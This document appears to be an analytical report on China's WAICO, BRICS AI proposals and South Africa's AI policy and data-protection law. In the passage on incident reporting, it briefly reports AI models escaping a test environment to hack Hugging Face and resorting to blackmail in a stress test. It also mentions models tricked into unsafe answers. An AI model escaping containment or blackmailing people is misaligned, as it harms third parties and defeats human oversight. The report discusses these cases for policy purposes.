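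Some treaties bind a country as soon as it signs, while others require ratification. If ratification is required, signing shows that a government intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty in the meantime, but the country takes on the treaty's full duties only when it ratifies. The Chinese ministry's account and SESEC's summary don't explain which kind this is, how many ratifications it might need or when it enters into force. SESEC describes the later eight countries as "acceding", which normally means accepting a treaty in full in one step, but Fudan University's account says they signed, like the first 29.

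Under section 231 of South Africa's constitution, both houses of Parliament normally have to approve an international agreement before it binds the country. Ministers only have to table technical, administrative and executive agreements. Membership of a new international organisation, perhaps with annual fees, doesn't look like a routine technical matter, so Parliament would probably have to vote on it. Until it does, "founding signatory" is the more accurate term for South Africa.

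### The Council, the Secretariat and the missing rules

According to SESEC, a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups and other subsidiary bodies. SESEC mentions only non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as possible observers. If that is the complete list, a South African university, company or civil-society group could take part only through its government or by invitation to a working group.

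According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are to help countries build AI skills through training and joint research, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI. This differs from Ma's 2025 description, which put guidelines first. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for former Soviet states, lists more technical functions: harmonising standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. So it isn't clear yet whether WAICO will mainly be a training agency or a place where governments write rules.

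South Africa's influence will depend on how the Council votes, who pays and who appoints the head of the Secretariat. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry describes these rules. If each country has one vote and a majority decides, the other members could outvote China. If the Council works by consensus, as BRICS does, either South Africa or China could block a proposal it disliked. Votes weighted by contributions would favour China heavily.

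WAICO would depend on Beijing for most of its money even under an ordinary formula for fees. China pays about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, Russia about 2 percent and Brazil about 1.4 percent. If WAICO's 37 signatories divided its costs on the same scale, China would pay roughly three-quarters. A member that pays that much can withhold money from a programme without winning a vote.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a rule

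Suppose a WAICO working group writes a voluntary test for AI assistants in clinics. A health ministry with no testing staff of its own copies the test into a tender, so companies that want the contract have to pass it. Ministries in neighbouring countries do the same, and developers start designing their products for the test. A few years later, a parliament needs a legal definition of a safe medical assistant and adopts the one everybody already uses, so WAICO's definition becomes law without WAICO having ordered anyone to use it.

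*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a set of expert comments published by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia. In it, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues that organisations gradually shape what counts as best practice when they bring governments together, train officials and coordinate research. On this view, WAICO could have an effect without replacing any existing forum, because its members can promote what they agreed in WAICO in more influential forums.

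Trade law could speed this up. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. For this purpose, a body counts as international if all WTO members can join it, and SESEC reports that WAICO is open to any state. China could therefore argue that another country's AI rules should follow a WAICO standard, though that country could reply that the drafting wasn't open or impartial enough. The argument would matter only once WAICO had produced a standard that companies and regulators took seriously.

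**Model evaluations** would give WAICO influence over what counts as "safe". Alvin Wang Graylin, an American technology executive and policy fellow who attended the July conference, heard from contacts close to Chinese regulators that the regulators understand safety mainly as security and control of information. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, also found that these regulators paid less attention to people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A test built on those priorities might check carefully whether a model avoids politically sensitive answers but barely check whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

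Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Countries could also recognise one another's results, so small countries wouldn't have to repeat expensive tests. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and argues that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. South African President Cyril Ramaphosa has also proposed an evaluation mechanism.

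Training works more slowly. An official who learned AI regulation from Chinese lecturers, using Chinese laws as examples, will probably think of those laws first when drafting an AI law at home. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which already includes one with Laos and one with BRICS.

Basu also expects China to use WAICO to settle positions before it takes them to the United Nations. If all 193 members of the General Assembly voted, a simple majority would be 97. The 37 signatories would need 60 more votes even if they all voted together, and Brazil, Iran and Georgia seldom agree. The bloc would be more useful to China in drafting, because a text that already has 37 supporters is harder to rewrite than one that only China supports. China has a similar channel inside the UN, a group on AI capacity building with about 80 members, which it chairs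 with Zambia, another founding signatory of WAICO.

### WAICO and the UN's own AI bodies

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li proposed WAICO. The resolution set the terms for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

| | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 37 signatories by August 2026 | All 193 UN members, with contributions from other groups | 40 experts, serving as individuals |
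| Main work | Training, matching suppliers with users, cooperation on rules | Discussion of how to govern AI | A yearly report on the evidence |
| What it can decide | Its own programmes, working groups and observers | Nothing that binds governments | Its findings, but not what governments should do |

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues describe it as the first meeting of all UN members on the subject. Guterres argued there for a Global Fund for AI that would help pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had offered centres for a UN-supported training network. In the more than 1,500 written submissions, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building. If those submissions are representative, WAICO's emphasis on training matches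 what governments want.

Guterres apparently saw no conflict between the two. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that in Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative Xi put forward in 2023 and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." These remarks aren't strong evidence that the two will work well together, because a UN Secretary-General has good reason to be polite about a new body that promises to support the UN, particularly when its founder is present.

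Graylin interprets the overlap in two ways. WAICO could be a rival that sets standards and creates dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding, or a partner, since it aims to provide much the same training, computing power and data as Guterres's proposed fund. He thinks China intends WAICO to be a rival, but that it would act as a partner in practice. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and try to connect WAICO's programmes with the UN fund.

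WAICO has no obvious equivalent of the scientific panel. SESEC's description mentions no group of independent experts who could tell the Council that a member's model is unsafe. This matters most for evaluations, because the host is the member with the most models to test.

### A seat for excluded countries

Supporters of WAICO argue that developing countries have had to follow technical rules they didn't write. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese state website China.org.cn, complains that exclusive forums set the standards for new technologies and overlooked needs such as better farming and basic digital skills. It compares AI to nuclear technology, arguing that powerful countries often used safety as a pretext for keeping others out of that field. Djoomart Otorbaev, a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, which is a founding signatory,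 similarly argues in Beijing Review's *From technology challenger to rule maker* (2026) that developing countries must take part in AI and not just consume it.

This complaint is partly fair. SESEC presents WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which has close ties to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. South Africa does not belong to the partnership. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to it and have also signed up to WAICO, so the partnership isn't limited to rich countries. Every WAICO signatory can also speak in the UN dialogue. WAICO's main advantage for a small country would be practical help, such as engineers and courses, which the UN fund may take years to provide.

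The nuclear comparison is less convincing. Several people at the Shanghai conference wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it.

TICON Africa, a technology industry confederation, welcomed WAICO as a chance to build skills and speed up the continent's digital transformation, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Backs Global AI Cooperation Body*.

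### The chair for China

Critics reply that China proposed WAICO, hosts it, and has far more AI expertise than any other member. MP-IDSA calls this a first-mover advantage. Whoever founds an organisation can shape its early definitions and standards, and later negotiations start from those.

SESEC, which is less hostile to the project, notes that most members have limited technical abilities. This could matter more than the voting rules. A working group on how to test language models needs people who have tested them. If China sends 20 such people and Lesotho can spare none, the group will mostly discuss Chinese drafts, even if its procedures are fair.

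The critics also object to what China would teach. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, as most governments would, but Chatham House argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Caster warns that WAICO could make state control of information look like normal AI policy, and that Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, has given the organization legitimacy in Europe.

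WAICO's members can still refuse to follow China on policy. MP-IDSA cites Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines as countries that bought Chinese digital equipment but drew on EU and UN rules and their own traditions when making policy. Two of the three are founding signatories of WAICO. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. The July signing made that remark out of date, but his broader point still holds, because signing a vague agreement is easy for a government and doesn't commit it to Chinese views on censorship.

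China's position in WAICO also depends on its companies. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would gain little support without impressive Chinese models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, warns in the CEIAS collection that developers who give away their model weights can't charge much for the models, and may run short of the money to keep competing. If they stopped publishing strong models, governments would have one less reason to care what WAICO decided.

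Whether a seat would give South Africa a real say, or whether the chair would hold most of the power, depends largely on things South Africa can find out or influence. It can ask how the Council votes and who will run the Secretariat, and it can send its own specialists to the working groups. A country that sends no one to those groups will have little effect on the standards, even with a full vote in the Council.

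### What WAICO has done so far

By December 2026, WAICO had mostly collected signatures. Otorbaev wrote on 30 July that it had "officially" begun work two weeks earlier, but SESEC reported on 7 August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand the membership greatly, mainly by adding countries from the Global South.

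In their report on the July conference, Graylin and colleagues advised readers to watch for WAICO's first substantial work programme, and for any OECD member asking to become an observer, over the next 90 days. By early December, no such programme or request had become public, and neither had a budget or a permanent head. This is only weak evidence that WAICO is inactive, because a new organisation can spend months hiring staff and renting offices before it publishes anything.

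The 5,000 training places, the regional centres and the weather-warning system that Xi announced alongside WAICO are promises by the Chinese government, not by WAICO, and the government could keep them without it. On the evidence so far, Blablová sees the organisation mostly as a way of grouping AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

In October, China's commerce ministry promised WAICO members easier treatment under China's export rules, which is the clearest advantage of membership so far. The ministry did not need a Council vote to make that promise and would not need one to withdraw it.

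## What does South Africa want, and what can it use?

President Cyril Ramaphosa gave Xi's AI plans one sentence of support at the BRICS summit and spent much more of his speech on controls that Xi had not offered. He spoke on 13 September, the day Xi proposed the open source community. In *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*, Mzekandaba (2026) quotes him as agreeing with Xi's proposal for "an AI ecosystem for BRICS". The phrase could mean the community, the cloud platform, or both. Ramaphosa promised no money, engineers or data for either.

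The public broadcaster Channel Africa put the endorsement in its headline, *SA President backs China's proposal for BRICS AI ecosystem*. The South African government's news agency left it out, and so did Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). The omission is odd for Chinese state media, though the endorsement was a single sentence that an editor could easily have missed.

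AI was not among South Africa's stated priorities before the BRICS summit. The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India* lists trade, industrialisation and African infrastructure. The group the Presidency named to support Ramaphosa included neither of the two ministers most involved in AI. One of them, Blade Nzimande, was in Shanghai that weekend for the Pujiang forum.

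### The five requests

Ramaphosa said that developers themselves were warning about AI that could carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or escape human control. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he agreed with Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, that AI companies should face outside checks and audits. allAfrica reports that several AI executives were also calling for a worldwide slowdown at the time. Ramaphosa did not call for a slowdown. He wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology, and proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, supported by four other measures.

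Evaluation would probably be the hardest to organise. BRICS would need testers who don't work for the developers, computers to run the models, questions the developers haven't seen, and freedom to publish bad results. It would also need access to the models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, but OpenAI and Anthropic decide who sees theirs before release, and no BRICS government regulates them at home. The mechanism would therefore probably start with Chinese models, and China might not welcome the results. The testers could still do useful work that large developers tend to neglect, such as checking answers in isiZulu or Amharic.

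"Meaningful human control" requires a person who can overrule the system and has the time and information to do so. Staff who monitor Huawei's cameras for South Africa's passenger railway seem to have that power, because they look at the footage before deciding whether to send anyone. But if one person had to approve 120 alarms an hour, they would have 30 seconds for each and might soon stop checking the footage properly. A rule on human control would have to cover workloads as well as who makes the final decision.

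Mandatory incident reporting needs a law that states who must report, what counts as an incident, and who receives the report. Ramaphosa said there had already been serious incidents. Mzekandaba gives two examples that a law would have to treat differently. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which harmed a real company. In the other, models resorted to blackmail during a stress test by Anthropic. If developers had to report every bad test result as an incident, they might run fewer tests.

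Ramaphosa's request for stronger safeguards as AI becomes more capable is in tension with his support for Xi. Regulators would have to choose a measure of danger, such as how much a model helps an amateur attack a computer network, and set a level at which extra rules apply. A company can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but it can't recall published weights, and users can train the safeguards away. An open source community could follow Ramaphosa's principle only if someone tested each model before publication and sometimes withheld it. Xi did not mention this step in New Delhi.

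Ramaphosa's last request was for investment in "sovereign AI capacity", so that developing countries could run and govern AI themselves. He gave no figure and did not say who would pay. In the same speech he backed a gradual expansion of the New Development Bank, the lender that BRICS countries founded, and welcomed talks on a new investment platform and a guarantee scheme. The bank could lend for data centres and power supplies, although Ramaphosa did not suggest this. It would be less suited to paying people to test models or collect isiZulu text, because that work brings in no revenue to repay a loan.

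By early December there was no public sign that another BRICS member had taken up any of the five requests, and WAICO had not published a work programme that could include them. Like Xi, Ramaphosa made his proposals a day too late for the leaders' declaration. Other members could also argue that the work belongs with the United Nations. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that the BRICS foreign ministers had asked for AI governance under the UN a year earlier. South Africa could reply that the UN's scientific panel reviews evidence and doesn't test models. South Africa's next good opportunity is in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

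### An AI policy with invented sources

South Africa was asking BRICS for AI rules while it had no national AI policy. Cabinet had approved a draft in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then found that some of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

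A language model had apparently made up the references. Channel Africa reports that Malatsi admitted a "massive oversight" and a failure to disclose that AI was used to compile them. The department suspended two officials while it investigated and appointed a panel of seven experts to review the text and replace the bad citations.

The formal withdrawal took until June, when Cabinet approved it and said that a rework would let the policy set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the legal notice to 12 June, two days after the original deadline for public comments.

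The draft had proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. Such an authority could have received the incident reports that Ramaphosa wanted. The new version may be quite different. In July, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy. Health officials probably know better than communications officials what a clinic needs, but a foreign supplier would then deal with several departments, some with little experience of buying AI.

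The timetable has also slipped. The communications department had planned to send the new policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to ITWeb. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September Malatsi promised only to have a draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March. Public comment will follow, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). A final policy therefore looks unlikely before mid-2027.

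TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Unlike a policy, which sets out the government's intentions for its departments, an Act could oblige companies to report incidents and punish those that don't.

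During his visit to Silicon Valley in November, Ramaphosa also told officials to finish an AI action plan within 90 days of the delegation's return. The plan is meant to name the responsible institutions and cover funding for start-ups and partnerships for infrastructure. The deadline is around 20 February 2027, several weeks before the policy is due at Cabinet, so the government may decide what to build and with whom before it has settled its rules.

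### What data-protection law allows

South Africa's privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, already applies to many uses of AI. Organisations have had to comply with it since July 2021. It gives extra protection to health information and restricts the use of automated profiling alone to make decisions with serious consequences for a person. It also requires organisations to tell the Information Regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorised access to personal data. This is a limited form of the incident reporting Ramaphosa asked for, but it would not cover an AI agent that damaged a power station without exposing anyone's data.

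The rules on sending data abroad matter most for the Chinese offer, and they apply equally to chatbots hosted in China and the United States. A South African hospital may send personal information to a company in another country only on certain grounds, such as the patient's consent, or a law or contract that protects the data about as well as South African law does. It may also need the regulator's permission in advance to send health records to a country with inadequate protection.

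The rules on sending data abroad don't apply if the hospital runs an open Chinese model on its own machine. The law therefore makes China's free models easier to use than the BRICS cloud platform, at least until Beijing says where the platform's servers would be. Foreign governments may still be able to obtain data hosted in South Africa, though. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored in Johannesburg, and Chinese law requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work.

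### Computers, power and people

The Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town runs South Africa's main public supercomputing service. Its Lengau machine opened in 2016 and could perform about a quadrillion calculations a second. One Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly as many, though at the lower precision that AI needs. Lengau worked well for climate models and chemistry, but it wasn't designed to train large language models.

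An earlier national AI framework called for investment in supercomputing, according to the OECD. South Africa might also borrow capacity from Europe. In October TechCentral ran an article on how LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, could help close South Africa's AI computing gap. Shared research machines usually give each team a limited amount of time, so they suit jobs that finish, such as fine-tuning a model on isiZulu medical questions, but are poorly suited to running an assistant that nurses need at any hour. A health department could train a model on a public machine and then pay a local company to run it.

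Electricity is less of an obstacle to this sort of AI than South Africa's reputation suggests. Eskom, the state power company, cut supplies on more than 300 days in 2023, but the cuts have been much rarer since March 2024. A hundred servers, each large enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, would draw about 1 megawatt, or perhaps 1.5 with cooling, which is about 0.005 percent of the national peak demand of around 30,000 megawatts. Electricity is a bigger obstacle for large commercial data centres, and for a rural clinic whose only computer goes off when the local line fails.

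Skilled people are probably scarcer than electricity in South Africa. The country spends about 0.6 percent of its GDP on research and development, compared with China's 2.8 percent. But it does have specialists in building AI for African languages, the work a Chinese partner would find hardest. In 2024 Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, released InkubaLM, a model for five African languages, including isiZulu and isiXhosa. It has only 0.4 billion parameters, so it could fit on a phone, but it contains far less knowledge than a large Chinese model.

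More language data is also available than a few years ago. The South African Centre for Digital Language Resources, at North-West University, collects text and speech in the country's official languages. African Next Voices, a project with teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, has recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. Recordings of everyday conversation help a computer interpret a caller's speech, but they contain few correct descriptions of drug doses. Clinicians would still have to write or check those.

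This suggests that the proposed Chinese-backed talent centre would be better used for joint projects than for general lectures on AI. Chinese engineers could provide models and experience of running them, while South African linguists and nurses could provide examples and judge the models' answers. South Africa should settle who owns the resulting data before the work starts, because it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

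### Who already supplies the cloud

China's offer has to compete with what many foreign technology companies already sell in South Africa. When Ramaphosa visited Microsoft in November, its South African chief executive, Vukani Mngxati, said the data centre it opened in 2019 was the country's first by a hyperscaler, an operator of very large cloud networks. SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) reports that they also discussed skills and data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data. Huawei opened a cloud service in Johannesburg in the same month that Microsoft opened its data centre, so Mngxati's claim depends partly on whether Huawei counts as a hyperscaler.

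| Company | Ownership | Business in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | American | Cloud data centres since 2019 |
| Amazon Web Services | American | Cloud data centres around Cape Town since 2020 |
| Google Cloud | American | Cloud data centres in Johannesburg since 2024 |
| Huawei Cloud | Chinese | Cloud service from Johannesburg since 2019 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese | Partnership with the South African IT company BCX since 2022 |
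| Teraco | South African founders; Digital Realty, an American company, bought a majority stake in 2022 | Rents out data-centre space |
| Africa Data Centres | Part of Cassava Technologies, the group of Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa | Rents out data-centre space |

American companies run three of the five cloud services in the table, and another American company controls one of the two landlords. In March 2025 Microsoft said it would spend a further 5.4 billion rand, or about $300 million, on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027. That is also only an announcement, but nothing China offered South Africa in September included an amount or a date.

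China's main advantage is in models that other companies can host. In 2025 Cassava, an African company, announced plans for an "AI factory" in South Africa with about 3,000 Nvidia chips. A customer could run a Chinese open-weight model there, and the US licensing rule seems to allow this as long as no Chinese company uses the computing power. A hospital or university would probably find this more useful than joining China's or the US's programme, because it could replace the model or the host without replacing both.

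### Washington, Beijing and the argument at home

Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in Ramaphosa's office, has spoken for the government on ties with both China and Silicon Valley. In June, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), she told Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, that South Africa had always regarded China as a reliable friend and wanted more cooperation on cybersecurity and infrastructure. In November she announced that Cabinet welcomed Ramaphosa's trip to Silicon Valley.

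The trip produced few announcements for its size. About 300 people from government, business, universities and research, including students, travelled to California. They went to meet companies, investors and researchers, and to learn about the uses and risks of AI, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa to engage US tech giants on SA’s AI future* (2026). The South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley, California, United States of America* (2026) describes it as a learning visit to inform the country's approach to AI. In SAnews' *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery* (2026), the only new money Ntshavheni mentioned was a venture capital fund seeded by a South African entrepreneur. She did not give the fund's size or name any new investment by an American company.

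Ramaphosa had good reason to approach the companies directly, because relations with Washington had been poor. In 2025 the United States put a 30 percent tariff on many South African goods and boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg. Representative Ronny Jackson introduced a bill to review the relationship and consider sanctions on South African officials, citing the country's ties with China among other reasons. A closer AI partnership with Beijing could give Jackson and his supporters another argument, even if it involved nothing more sensitive than courses and free models.

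Two parties in the government split responsibility for AI policy. Nzimande, who runs the scientific relationship with China, led the South African Communist Party for more than two decades. His complaint in Shanghai that "certain nation-states" were turning science into a weapon was close to Beijing's language. But his demand that developing countries co-own technology would apply to Chinese suppliers too. Malatsi, who is responsible for the national AI policy, belongs to the Democratic Alliance, a business-friendly party that joined the governing coalition in 2024.

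Malatsi's sharpest dispute over a foreign supplier involved Starlink, Elon Musk's American satellite internet service. In 2025 he proposed letting foreign telecoms companies invest in local development instead of selling 30 percent of their South African business to historically disadvantaged groups, which would have helped Starlink enter the market. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, the African National Congress MP who chairs Parliament's communications committee, objected that the plan would weaken laws meant to redress apartheid. The same objection could arise over AI if a Chinese cloud company wanted special terms.

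The main criticism of the government's AI work in 2026 concerned competence more than China. In August, Rejoice Malisa-van der Walt argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* (2026) that the revised policy had to win back public trust. Sangoni-Diko told an industry symposium in July that good governance could be an advantage in AI rather than an obstacle to innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Neither argument favours Washington or Beijing, but both matter to the choice, because a government that can't check the references in its own policy will struggle to check the claims of a supplier from any country.

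South Africa can work fairly easily with both China and the United States on courses, research and cloud storage, but cybersecurity will be harder. Ntshavheni raised it with Wang, and it was also on the agenda in California. A company that protects a government network has to know where the network is weak, and the American and Chinese governments would each worry about what the other's companies could learn. South Africa could have American and Chinese companies protect separate networks, but it would need its own specialists to keep those networks apart.

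## Does the cooperation give China lasting influence?

CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South*, a November 2026 article from a Chinese business school, presents Xi's BRICS proposal as another step in Beijing's efforts to make China a leader in developing and governing AI. Few analysts would dispute that Beijing wants this. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that leadership in AI would have a "lead goose effect". The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* explains that he meant other countries would have to follow the leader, as a flock follows its lead goose.

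Analysts disagree about whether other countries are following China's lead. China has lasting influence over a government if that government makes different decisions because of China and keeps making them after the free courses end. Chinese AI could lead to this in four steps: people adopt it, they come to depend on it, Beijing uses their dependence as leverage over their government, and the government aligns its AI rules with China's. The process can stop after any step, so download figures are poor evidence of how a government will vote.

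### What the analysts argue, and for whom

MP-IDSA, which India's defence ministry funds, makes one of the strongest claims, that the popularity of China's AI models is creating "strategic dependencies". It describes China's AI diplomacy as consisting of open-weight models, networks for training and research, and institutions such as WAICO. It also cites a Chinese observer who expects mass adoption to make China the "mother ship" for every system built on its platforms. MP-IDSA gives evidence that the models are popular, but none that their popularity is creating dependencies.

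Basu, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University and consultant to the UN Development Programme who wrote his essay for a Carnegie programme that promotes democracy, is more doubtful. He agrees that Huawei's place in other countries' networks gives Beijing some leverage. But he thinks developing countries are unlikely to accept China's state-centred approach wholesale, because most of them want to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time. He also thinks Washington's retreat has given Beijing an opening. Early in 2026 the Trump administration left two international groups, one that promoted human rights online and one that helped countries build cybersecurity skills.

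The Atlantic Council has published two relevant analyses, both meant to help democracies compete with China. In one, Thibaut expects bundled contracts to keep customers but lists reasons they might leave: worries about surveillance and debt, growing awareness of dependence, and products poorly suited to local conditions. The other, *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*, written soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, focuses more on American companies losing markets.

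These institutes mostly serve readers in countries that compete with China, which gives them some reason to emphasise the threat. Jiang (2026), deputy director of BRICS studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, has the opposite incentive. The Fudan centre that published Jiang's report also supports Chinese government courses on AI. Yet *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* describes a group whose members want different things. Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa each want to lead in their own way, their data laws differ, and some rely heavily on American technology. These admissions are more credible because Jiang wants the cooperation to succeed.

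### Who has adopted Chinese AI?

The evidence for adoption is good, at least among developers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, cites a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models through one account. In that study, Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent by late 2025.

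OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily, so the study is a good guide to what developers choose when they are free to switch. It doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT's own website or ministries that run a model on their own machines. The speed of the rise also weakens the claim that these users are dependent, because developers who moved to Chinese models within a year could presumably leave just as fast.

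Ordinary people have tried Chinese AI too. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release. It warns that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese AI may become the default in much of the Global South. This is plausible, but people who try a free chatbot can stop using it at any time.

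Use by large organisations would be better evidence of lasting influence, but some of the examples are weak. China Daily's *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026) begins with a "digital human" at Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company. It uses a Chinese company's technology to demonstrate services and explain financial results to visitors in an exhibition hall. Safaricom could switch it off without disrupting its phone service.

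China is much stronger in older digital technology. The Atlantic Council counted more than 750 Chinese telecoms and digital projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, worth over $70 billion. It reports that Chinese suppliers charge 30 to 40 percent less than European and American ones and adapt their products to local needs. But new Chinese financing averaged $4 billion a year from 2006 to 2020 and then fell, well before the current interest in AI.

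In Southeast Asia, Chinese companies also own many of the services people use every day. Alibaba's Lazada and ByteDance's TikTok Shop have up to half of the online shopping market in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Pitlo's Xinhua column *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (2026) adds that Chinese investors hold stakes in several of the region's payment apps, and that Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres in Malaysia in June.

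### Can users leave?

Defenders of Chinese AI reply that open-weight models make countries less dependent. APP, Pakistan's state news agency, relays this argument from the Chinese outlet China Economic Net, which says that customers of closed American models often have to send their data across borders, while an open model lets them keep it at home. The argument is correct when the model runs on the user's own machine.

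The reply is weaker for the largest models. Chatham House gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, these take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the eight Nvidia H200 chips in one server can hold. Most ministries would have to rent the model from a company with bigger machines, so they would depend on somebody else's computers, though they could still choose between hosts.

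Users can also replace the model itself, and some open alternatives are not Chinese. Nvidia has released an open model, Nemotron 3.5, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants fewer American restrictions on open AI. The imaginary South African health department might need a few months to test and adapt a replacement, but it would not have to rebuild its network.

The Atlantic Council worries about a "flywheel", in which a developer uses data from a model's users to improve the model and attract more users. This could entrench a popular Chinese chatbot, but it doesn't work for downloaded weights, because the developer never sees what people ask. For the same reason, MP-IDSA's claim that cooperation gives Chinese companies valuable foreign data is more convincing for online services and joint projects than for the free models that Beijing talks about most.

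Dependence on China is more likely to come from hardware than from AI models. The Diplomat's *Coded Dependence* (2025) describes a project that the Malaysian company Skyvast promoted as the country's first "sovereign, full stack AI infrastructure". The plan combined a DeepSeek model with Huawei chips, more than 3,000 of them by 2026. Skyvast could swap the model for another fairly cheaply. The chips would be much harder to replace, because engineers have to adapt software written for Huawei's chips before it will run well on Nvidia's. Malaysia would own the machines but rely on Huawei for spare parts and next-generation hardware.

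The Philippines has a broader version of the same problem. Amador, Baladjay and Carrozza (2025), in *Navigating digital transformation and geopolitical rivalry*, find Chinese technology deeply embedded in the country's telecoms, data centres, financial apps and public projects. Philippine officials have many reasons to distrust Beijing, including a territorial dispute in the South China Sea, but replacing the technology would take years.

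China's AI exports may build on this older equipment. The Atlantic Council found that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, accounted for nearly 40 percent of the overseas AI projects in a database of 15 large Chinese technology companies. Huawei can easily sell AI to a government that already uses its network. But the database can't show how many of those governments would have bought from Huawei even without its network, for example because it was the cheapest.

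### Has Beijing used AI to put pressure on anyone?

By early December 2026, there was no well-documented public case of a developing country's government changing a decision because Beijing had threatened to withhold AI. Such a case would be the clearest proof of leverage.

Critics usually cite cases of surveillance. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa was sending data to China every evening, which Beijing has denied. It also cites a 2019 investigation which found that Huawei engineers had helped Zambian officials monitor political opponents, which Huawei has denied. If the reports are accurate, China gained secrets in Addis Ababa that could help it negotiate, and perhaps a grateful government in Zambia that could vote with it. Neither case shows Beijing forcing a government to do something.

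The best-documented use of leverage over AI is by the United States. As Jiang recounts, Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, travelled to the Emirates twice during the negotiations and said that "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp".

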